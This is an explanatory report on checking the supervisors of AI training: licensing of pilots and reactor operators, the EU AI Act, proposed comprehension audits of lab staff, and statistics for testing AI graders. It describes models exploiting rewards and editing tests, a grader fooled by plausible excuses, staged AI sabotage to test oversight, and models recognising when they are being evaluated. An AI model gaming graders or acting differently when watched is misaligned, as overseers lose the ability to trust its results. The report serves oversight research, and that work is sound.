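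A medical certificate becomes less informative as the holder's knowledge goes out of date. In one study from Choudhry and colleagues' review, 289 specialists in internal medicine, certified 5 to 15 years earlier, answered examination questions. Those certified longer ago tended to score lower (the correlation was about −0.3). At the time of the review, the American Board of Internal Medicine required periodic re-examination only of doctors first certified in or after 1990, so the doctors with the oldest certificates did not have to renew them.

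### US airline pilots

US aviation combines a strict experience requirement with repeated tests. Since 2013, first officers at US passenger airlines have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. Previously they could fly with a commercial certificate, which took about 250 hours.

The hours are only one requirement. Candidates take a course that includes simulator training, then pass a written exam and a practical test with oral questions and flying. Airlines train and test them again on the aircraft they will fly. Captains must pass a proficiency check every year and take another check or a simulator course in between. Regulators also accept fewer hours from pilots with structured training, 750 from military pilots and 1,000 from graduates of approved four-year aviation degree programs, so they already treat some hours as worth more than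 others.

Congress ordered the change after Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 and killed 50 people. Both pilots had well over 1,500 hours. When a warning signalled that the aircraft was about to stall, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. He had failed several flight tests and had not told the airline about all of them. The new hours rule would have let both pilots fly, but a full record of the captain's test results might have stopped him. Congress also ordered a shared database of pilots' records, but the regulator was slow to build it. In 2019 an Atlas Air cargo plane crashed in Texas. Its first officer had about 5,000 hours and had concealed failures in training at earlier employers.

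These two crashes don't show that the hours rule is useless, since nobody can count the weak pilots it kept out. The overall safety record doesn't show whether the rule works either. Between the Colgan crash and January 2025, no crash of a large US airliner carrying passengers killed more than one person, but the rule took effect more than four years into that period. European airlines can employ first officers with around 200 hours, but they also train them differently, so it is hard to use Europe as a test of the rule.

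### Nuclear reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each person who operates a reactor's controls. Its examination standard, NUREG-1021, covers how to write and mark the tests. An operator answers 75 multiple-choice questions and a senior operator answers 100, and the pass mark is 80%. Candidates then carry out individual tasks while an examiner questions them, and respond to equipment failures as part of a crew in a simulator. They also need experience at a power plant and must have personally made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity.

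The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, pass an operating test every year, and pass a written exam at least every two years. Someone who has been away from the controls must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. The time requirement is partly based on recent practice, which avoids a weakness of counting years over a whole career.

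Simulators let operators practise accidents that most will never see, but only those that someone has anticipated. The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania held licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 1979, when a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. One of their instruments showed a high water level, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and the core partly melted. A presidential commission found that the simulator they had trained on could not reproduce the combination of rising water level and falling pressure that they faced.

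The NRC later required simulators that match the operator's own plant. No US commercial reactor has had a comparable accident since, but equipment, emergency procedures and the sharing of incident reports also improved. With so few accidents, researchers could hardly show that operators with higher exam scores prevent more of them.

### Competency-based medical training

Medical training after university has traditionally lasted a fixed number of years. In competency-based training, a doctor moves on once supervisors have seen her do the work well enough. Canada began introducing a national version, Competence by Design, in 2017. It divides each specialty into activities, such as assessing an unstable patient or performing a common operation. Supervisors watch the trainee perform each activity several times and record how much help she needed, and a committee reviews the record. Most programmes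 still take roughly as long as they did before, partly because hospitals depend on trainees to staff wards.

There is good evidence that watching someone work can reveal differences that matter to patients. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit a video of one weight-loss operation. Other surgeons rated the videos without knowing who was operating. Surgeons rated in the lowest quarter for skill had complications in 14.5% of their cases, compared with 5.2% for those in the highest quarter.

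There is weaker evidence for ratings given during training. In *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes*, Kendrick and colleagues (2023) found no relationship between new US surgeons' final ratings and their patients' results. Surgical supervisors may be reluctant to mark down a trainee they work with every day. Trainees with poor ratings may also never have graduated, and their absence from the study could account for some of this result. A developer that copied this system would do better to have people who don't know its supervisors judge their work.

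### No licence exists for training a frontier model

No country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) or to supervise its training. Developers also do not seem to require proof of understanding before proceeding with their own work. Bodkin and colleagues looked for a published assurance scheme that would stop development unless the responsible staff could show that they understood what they were building, and found none. They discuss a proposal for governments to license the private bodies that check developers, but the developers' own staff would still be unlicensed.

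Bodkin and colleagues also point out that existing licences, including those for reactor operators, certify knowledge of systems whose principles engineers understand well. A reactor examiner can mark an answer wrong because the physics is settled, but nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour in the same way.

This is a good reason not to expect a single exam for AI supervisors, but it doesn't rule out testing them. Much of what a supervisor needs to know is fairly ordinary. She should be able to read scoring code, draw a proper sample of outputs and recognise documented ways models exploit rewards, and she should know who can stop a run. Examiners could test all of this without a theory of how models work. They would have more trouble testing judgement about a new kind of failure, and a licence might give outsiders false confidence in that judgement.

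### What the EU AI Act asks of staff

The EU's AI Act, amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, sets some requirements for staff, but they mostly apply to people who operate finished systems.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, but now requires them to take measures that support it. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), a company should in practice document its training and awareness programmes but need not certify that any individual is competent. A developer could therefore meet this duty without testing its staff.

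Two other articles are more demanding, but apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits and can intervene or stop it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is vague about how much these people must understand. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not specify whether a degree, a period of service or a test would prove that competence. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new starting dates for these rules as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

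The Act covers even less of the training process itself. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which gives regulators a record of the work but doesn't establish that the people who did it were competent.

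Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists performance evaluation and termination decisions among the high-risk uses of AI. An EU data vendor that used an AI system to decide which raters to dismiss would probably need a competent person to oversee that system from December 2027. Oddly, the Act would not require the same competence of the engineer who turned those raters' judgements into a reward.

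### Fast-changing methods and rare failures

Experience is more useful when the work stays the same. Flying an airliner changes slowly enough that lessons from ten years ago mostly still apply. An AI engineer with ten years' experience at the end of 2026 gained the first six years of it before ChatGPT existed. Some of what she learned remains useful, such as how to read the measurements of a training run and when to distrust a surprisingly good result. But her experience of checking code that colleagues wrote by hand may not prepare her to supervise hundreds of AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said that people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

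Tests also go out of date as methods change. A question about a known way for models to cheat becomes less useful once every engineer has heard of it, and the next model may cheat differently. Writing new questions takes time from the few people who understand the latest methods. Those people are often the ones the developer wants to test, so someone else would have to write their exam.

Feedback is also scarce. The engineer in the earlier calculation had a 63% chance of encountering a one-in-1,000 failure within ten years. If she recognises only one such failure in five, her chance of learning directly from one drops to about 18%. She may also become more confident with each run that appears to go well. Developers have the same difficulty with tests because they can plant only the failures they have discovered or imagined, which was also the problem with the simulator before Three Mile Island.

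Sharing reports of incidents would help with both problems. If ten laboratories reported their failures to one another in enough detail, each could train and test its staff on ten times as many cases. Developers can also stage failures. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the company's oversight would catch the sabotage. The proposal is mainly about automated oversight, but a developer could use the same exercise to test the staff on duty, much as examiners test reactor operators in a simulator, ideally without telling the staff which week to expect it.

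Developers could use data they already collect to test whether credentials and experience predict how well raters judge. They know each rater's degree and years of work, and can score the rater's answers to hidden test questions. About 50 raters would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, but a correlation of 0.07 would take about 1,600, slightly more than the whole team that xAI tested in September 2025. The developer could also hire a few candidates without the usual credentials and compare their work with everyone else's, to limit selection effects. The people who design and approve training runs are too few for such a study, and their work has no answer key. A developer would have to judge them on how they handle staged failures and how well they can explain what they have approved.

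## Do the responsible staff understand the work that AI does for them?

Nobody has tested this inside a laboratory, but some staff say that they no longer follow the work closely. In the invented example, a colleague approved an AI-written change to the grader after reading only a summary. If the colleague could not have explained what the exception for good reasons would do, they approved the change on the record without supervising it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Someone who does not understand the work can still refuse to approve it, but has no good basis for deciding when to.

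Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding what the model produced.

### Learning with an AI assistant

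The best evidence that AI help reduces understanding comes from a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Everyone could search the web, and a random half could also ask a chat assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

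The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the maximum. The AI group was also not significantly faster. The score gap was widest on finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught people the library.

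Results within the AI group varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
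| Started with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

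The experiment measured what people learned about an unfamiliar tool in an hour, not whether an experienced engineer understands a change her AI agents have made to a system she knows well. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user than a chat assistant does. That seems likely to me, but they did not test it.

Self-reports are less clear evidence of how well people understand AI-written code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants rated their understanding of generated code only slightly below that of their own code, and about half reported no difference. Yet in 33 interviews after the experiment, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. People may not notice what they have missed in a particular piece of code, so a laboratory can't rely on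 its staff to report gaps in their understanding.

Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described using AI to take on work that had been beyond their reach. Some had learned new skills. But this means some people are now responsible for work they could not have done alone and may not be able to check alone.

### What laboratory staff say and what code reviews show

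Bodkin and colleagues collected statements from people inside the AI laboratories. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company had reached a stage at which people step in only for exceptions and was moving towards one in which Claude starts most of the agents.

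These few quotations were chosen by researchers who want more oversight, so they can't show how common the problem is. They are still worth taking seriously, because staff have little to gain by admitting such things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way companies build and deploy AI agents weakens human oversight. Agents ask users for approval as they work, so every user becomes an overseer too.

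Better figures exist for open-source AI projects, whose code reviews are public. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, comparing January to March 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted how many accepted code changes someone other than the author had reviewed, and how many comments people left on particular lines.

| Type of code change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
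|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| From accounts that submit changes in bulk | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

Reviewers were about as likely as before to look at an ordinary change, but they left less than half as many comments per line. Reviews of bulk changes fell partly because the mix of projects changed. In projects active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of bulk changes in June 2026.

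The monthly figures also show that comments per line fell mostly because changes grew larger, and less because reviewers wrote fewer comments. Among changes with no detected AI use, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers may still be overwhelmed, since a regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which need few comments.

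A comment is also a rough sign of understanding. A reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add, or can comment on its spelling without understanding it. AI reviewers may now catch the simpler errors first, leaving people less to comment on. The comparison between AI and other code is weaker still, because AI use was detectable only when a coding tool left a trace. The "no detected AI use" group therefore includes some AI-written code. The leading laboratories may review their private code more or less carefully than open-source projects review theirs.

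### How much understanding is enough?

Staff cannot read everything, so a laboratory needs to decide what they must understand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee AI in a particular job. The person must be able to find faults in a plausible answer, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognise when to stop the work and call for help. Someone who lacks one of these abilities cannot make up for it by being very good at another.

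Lin and colleagues would test whether staff understand the work by having them complete tasks without AI help. A software engineer might have to find a planted bug, trace the causes of a past incident or explain the assumptions a piece of code relies on. Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, because AI assistance hides the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they don't measure where the threshold lies or whether the collapse is sudden.

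When staff cannot reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues would change how the staff work with the AI, add a second reviewer, limit what the AI may do alone, or give the responsibility to people who can reach the threshold. They think it is unfair to blame an employee for failing to control something her employer made impossible to understand.

Chan and colleagues focus on the organisation instead. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work to check and distancing people from the details. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave far more complete records than people do and can free researchers' time for checking. They propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI and what permissions AI systems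 have. The most laborious is a retrospective on defects, in which a company records what review each defect had received and how long it took to find.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some measures of this type, such as how often people intervene in an agent's work. Someone may intervene because she understood the code and saw a mistake, or because the program crashed. Bodkin and colleagues also object that none of these measures has a threshold at which a company must stop. They propose an examination with consequences to fill that gap.

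### How a comprehension audit would work

The unit of a comprehension audit is a contribution, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. This could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and it may include hundreds of separate code changes. Bodkin and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

1. Auditors learn the laboratory's systems and methods, much as a new engineer would.
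2. They monitor code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and watch for signs of inattention, such as fewer review comments or little time spent inspecting what agents produce.
3. They select contributions within a fixed budget, some at random and others because something looks wrong.
4. They study each contribution, examine the people responsible and write a graded report.
5. The laboratory fixes any gap in understanding or appeals.
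6. Auditors and a review board look for trends across audits, revise the grading standards and report to the company's leadership, with an edited version for the public where possible.

In the fourth stage, auditors may decide after preparing that a meeting is unnecessary, for example because the records already show careful human work. They then write a short report explaining why. They can't skip meetings about contributions they drew at random, since this would bias the sample.

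The examination requires a deeper understanding of some parts of the work than of others. The last column below shows how these requirements apply to the invented change to the AI grader.

| Depth | What it covers | What the team would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed | What the grader does with each kind of altered test, and why the exception exists |
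| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | How scores changed in any trial run, and whether anything looked odd |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Nothing beyond what the field knows, so not why the model began editing tests |

The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which should take place soon enough afterwards to prevent cramming. The meeting lasts about 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. For each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible has to answer adequately. Staff must say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the auditors are grading what the team understood when it approved the contribution.

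Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case that an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes on the best model. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished run could therefore win on tests it never took, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change.

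The three grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. A pass may come with optional advice. A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a gap in a less critical area, or a gap left by someone who has moved on. A single critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important area, results in a fail.

After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including systems for internal use. An executive becomes responsible for the remedy, which auditors must confirm before the pause ends. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting is late, the same restrictions apply until it takes place.

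The team or its managers can appeal to the audit review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight group. The board can question both sides again or appoint new auditors, but it should rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, because the team could study before a second one. The restrictions normally remain during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid managers from punishing anyone for a poor result, so that staff have less reason to hide what they don't know.

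### How many audits a laboratory would need

Auditors can examine only a sample of contributions. If a share f of them would fail, a randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

To reach a detection probability p when a fraction f of contributions would fail, auditors need at least n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f) audits, rounded up. If 25% of contributions would fail, 16 audits give just under a 99% chance of detection, and 17 give more. The first three rows below match Bodkin and colleagues' table, and the last extends it.

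| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Random audits are good at finding a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose, but poor at finding one badly understood contribution among a hundred. Even if 17 random audits all pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

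The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but people on the same team share habits, tools and deadlines. Suppose that a quarter of a laboratory's many teams would fail every audit and the rest would fail none. Sixteen audits of 16 different teams would still have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If the auditors chose four teams and audited four contributions from each, the last three audits of each team would add no information, and the chance would drop to 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%. For real teams, the chance would be between these two figures. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by spreading their audits across many teams, but then they have more systems to learn.

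The formula also assumes that an auditor recognises every failure. If auditors notice only 60% of them, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits rather than 17. If they all miss the same type of gap, more audits will not reveal it.

### Rehearsed answers, less expert auditors and cost

Short notice and follow-up questions should make rehearsal harder, but the ban on AI help would need enforcement. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to confirm that participants followed the rule. Laboratory staff have more to lose by cheating than anonymous online workers, but they also have more reason to cheat, because a failed audit could delay a model's release. Auditors should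 probably hold the examination in person.

Cramming is less harmful than cheating in one respect, because a team that studies its own code the night before an audit does come to understand it. But a good audit result would be weak evidence that the team understands the contributions nobody audited. Bodkin and colleagues also hope that the possibility of an audit will make people check their work more carefully from the start. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify information from an automated system.

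The auditors will usually know less about a system than the people who built it. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors with the technical skills of a subject expert, full access to the code and a proper introduction to the laboratory, though their proposed pilot allows only about two weeks for this introduction. I think the gap in knowledge matters less when the code can settle the answer. In the fictional case, the auditor did not need to know beforehand how the software treated unfinished runs, because they could ask and then request to see it. Questions about why a team rejected another design are harder, because a fluent engineer can give a convincing reason that no record contradicts.

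Their pilot would include at least 22 audits over three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if 10% of contributions would fail. It would take two full-time auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory's staff about 150, apart from onboarding and arranging access. At the same pace, 90 audits in a quarter would need about eight auditors. A leading laboratory could easily afford this, but few people have the necessary skills, and many of those already work for the laboratories. Most of the outside organisations that might employ the rest depend on the laboratories for access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer mandatory audits in which the laboratory does not choose its auditor.

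### Would understanding the design reveal a flaw in the model?

The standard would often fail to catch a flaw in training. The engineer in the invented example could explain every line of her change to the grader, describe the trial run and pass, while training still taught the model to invent good excuses. A skilled auditor might ask how a model could exploit the exception, which might expose the flaw, but the standard does not require staff to predict or explain what a model learns.

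Bodkin and colleagues make clear that the audit tests comprehension rather than scientific judgement. In their second fictional case, an engineer sees a strange test result, reruns the test with a different random seed and reports only the second result. When questioned, he admits that he cannot justify leaving out the first. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did and can see the weakness in it. Limiting the audit to comprehension keeps the grade's meaning clear and gives people less reason to conceal mistakes, but a team can pass with a wrong conclusion about its own model.

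The case for the audit is that people who don't understand a system are unlikely to notice when it goes wrong. A 2014 study of three software projects by McIntosh and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provides some indirect support: participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. Nobody has shown that comprehension grades predict defects. A laboratory could test this by checking, in the retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose, whether contributions with poor audit grades had more defects.

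Some researchers would drop the requirement for human understanding and have AI systems check each other's work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that AI review is adequate on its own, and that people should remain responsible until someone makes a strong safety case for removing them. The review software is also code, so someone has to understand that too.

### No laboratory has reported a trial

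When Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026, they reported no real-world experience with them, and no laboratory seems to have announced a trial since. By that October, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could run such audits, but neither promise included testing what staff understand.

The proposed pilot would test whether auditors can prepare in time, whether meetings take place on schedule and whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. It would not halt any releases. As with raters, agreement would not show that the auditors were right. Bodkin and colleagues also concede that the pilot might find no gaps either because the staff understood their work or because the examination doesn't work. To help tell which, the pilot could include some engineers examined on a contribution they had only read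 about, without telling the auditors who they were. If those engineers passed as often as the people who did the work, the examination would be measuring fluency.

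## What can testing at scale show about an AI supervisor that no test of a person can?

Testing at scale can show that an AI supervisor's error rate is very low on a particular kind of case. A developer could give an AI grader 30,000 test cases in a day, while an auditor might question a team of engineers for 90 minutes. If the grader makes no mistakes and the cases are independent, its true error rate on such cases is probably below 0.01%, which no exam could show for a person. But this limit applies only to cases like those in the test, and it would be much higher if many of the cases were near-copies of one another.

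### What developers can do with a model but not with a person

The most obvious advantage is that an AI supervisor can be tested on far more cases than a person can. A rater who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 cases would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. She would probably change over that year, so her early results would no longer describe her. A developer can run many copies of an AI grader at once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, using AI graders to look for misbehaviour.

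A developer can also give an AI grader exactly the same case many times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a grader may judge the same answer correctly 49 times and wrongly the 50th. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) put each question to a model at least 100 times and found that a request the model nearly always refuses can occasionally produce useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. A person who saw the same case 100 times would remember her first answer and repeat it.

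Pairs of cases that differ in one detail can reveal why a grader makes mistakes. In the invented example, the grader takes points off answers that alter a test unless the model gives a good reason. The developer could collect 1,000 answers that alter a test without giving a reason, then make a second version of each that adds only a plausible excuse. If the grader penalises 990 of the originals but only 900 of the versions with excuses, the excuses account for the difference, apart from a little random variation. A person who saw both versions would notice that only the excuse had changed, so the developer would have to show them to different people, who might disagree for other reasons.

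The grader doesn't remember earlier tests if the developer starts each case in a fresh context window (the text a model has in front of it), as Williams and colleagues did with a model that had to tell tests from real conversations. The developer can therefore reuse a good test, which would soon lose its value with people. But some AI systems keep notes between tasks, and test cases that leak onto the internet may end up in a later model's training data.

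An AI grader's lack of memory also makes it easier to test the grader with planted errors. A developer could take 10,000 correct programs, break each in a known way, and count how many faults the grader misses. An engineer would start to look harder if half the code she reviewed were broken, but a grader that sees each program separately cannot tell how common the faults are. Like simulators for reactor operators, though, the test covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

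The developer can rerun the whole test after every change to the grader, and needs to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The engineer in the invented example had good reasons for adding her exception and changed only a sentence or two, but after that change the earlier test results were no longer good evidence about the grader.

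Finally, a test of one copy of an AI grader covers every other copy that has the same instructions, settings and tools, because all the copies share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusted. One human rater's exam result doesn't show how well another rater would do. If a developer tests a grader with plenty of time to reason, then runs it with less to save money, the test doesn't cover the grader in use.

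### How low an error rate a flawless test can show

The formula for the number of comprehension audits also gives an upper bound on a supervisor's error rate after a flawless test. Statisticians usually take this bound to be the rate p at which a supervisor would have only a 5% chance of judging all n independent cases correctly:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a supervisor makes no mistakes in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That bound is 5% for a person who makes no mistakes in 60 cases and 0.01% for an AI grader that makes none in 30,000. The person may be just as accurate, but 60 cases are too few to show it.

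Most graders will make some mistakes in a test that large. One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and ten raise it to about 17/n. A grader with ten mistakes in 30,000 cases would have a bound of about 0.06%, far lower than the bound for a person who got all 60 cases right.

The strength of the evidence about an error depends on how many cases could have revealed it. If only 300 of the 30,000 answers alter a test, and the grader catches all 300, the upper bound on its rate of missed tampering is 1%. The other 29,700 answers show only how often it penalises honest work. A developer that reports a single error rate for all 30,000 answers can easily hide this difference.

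### Why 30,000 cases may be worth only 594

A developer who needs 30,000 test cases is likely to write a few hundred templates and have a program or a model produce variants with different names, numbers or programming languages. If the grader misunderstands a template, it will probably get many of the template's variants wrong, so the hundredth variant adds much less information than the first.

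Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variants per template, and r is the correlation between results within a template. If r is 0, the variants are as informative as unrelated cases, and if r is 1, they all succeed or all fail. With 300 templates, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 594. The upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

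| How the developer builds 30,000 cases | Correlation within a template | Effective number of cases | Upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 unrelated cases | None | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000 templates, 10 variants each | 0.5 | 5,455 | 0.05% |
| 300 templates, 100 variants each | 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 300 templates, 100 variants each | 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 300 templates, 100 variants each | 1 | 300 | 1% |

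The developer gains far more from writing new templates than from adding variants. If results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, even a million variants of each of the 300 templates would provide only as much information as about 600 independent tests.

This correction is hard to apply to a test with no errors, because the results contain no information about whether the grader's failures cluster. The developer would have to estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the grader that did make mistakes. Otherwise, a cautious reader should count only the templates and use the 1% bound. A developer that wants outsiders to rely on "30,000 cases without an error" should at least say how many templates the cases came from.

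The same caution applies to repeating the same case. Running one case 500 times gives a good estimate of how often the grader gets that case wrong, but not of how often it gets other cases wrong.

### Large volumes and copies that share errors

Even an error rate of 0.01% produces 1,000 errors across ten million judgements. If 1,000 different raters each made one unrelated mistake, the mistakes would push the model in many directions and probably do little harm. But copies of a grader tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, so they consistently reward the model for that kind of answer.

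Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more common. Suppose a grader always accepts one type of bad excuse, which appears in one answer in 10,000 when training begins. The grader's error rate is 0.01%. If training raises the excuse's share to one answer in ten, the error rate becomes 10%, although nobody has changed the grader. A test on answers from the start of training would not have predicted this. Jones and colleagues mention a similar limit on their forecasts, because people who try to misuse a model may adapt their requests to what works.

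Adding a second, different grader helps, but it helps less if both graders find the same faults hard to spot. Suppose each grader misses 1% of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.01% of faults. Now suppose 10% of faults are hard to spot, and each grader misses a random tenth of those and none of the rest. Each still misses 1% of all faults, but both miss 0.1%, ten times as many as before.

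Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in ordinary software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar errors, and some inputs were hard for every version. This research predates language models by decades, but models from different developers may share even more errors because they learn from much of the same text.

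### Will the grader behave the same way in use?

The statistics above assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the supervisor will meet. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from test results requires this. They add that engineers had no method for calculating a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Developers often break this condition on purpose by collecting difficult or hostile cases, because those reveal the most faults. But a model's score on such cases may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues checked this with a set of OpenAI's tests made from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at 13 comparisons in which the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by at least half. The tests correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of them, about as often as guessing would.

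People may behave better than usual when they know they are being tested, and so may models. Several measurements in 2026 suggest that models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

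Williams and colleagues found a larger difference with GPT-5.2. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

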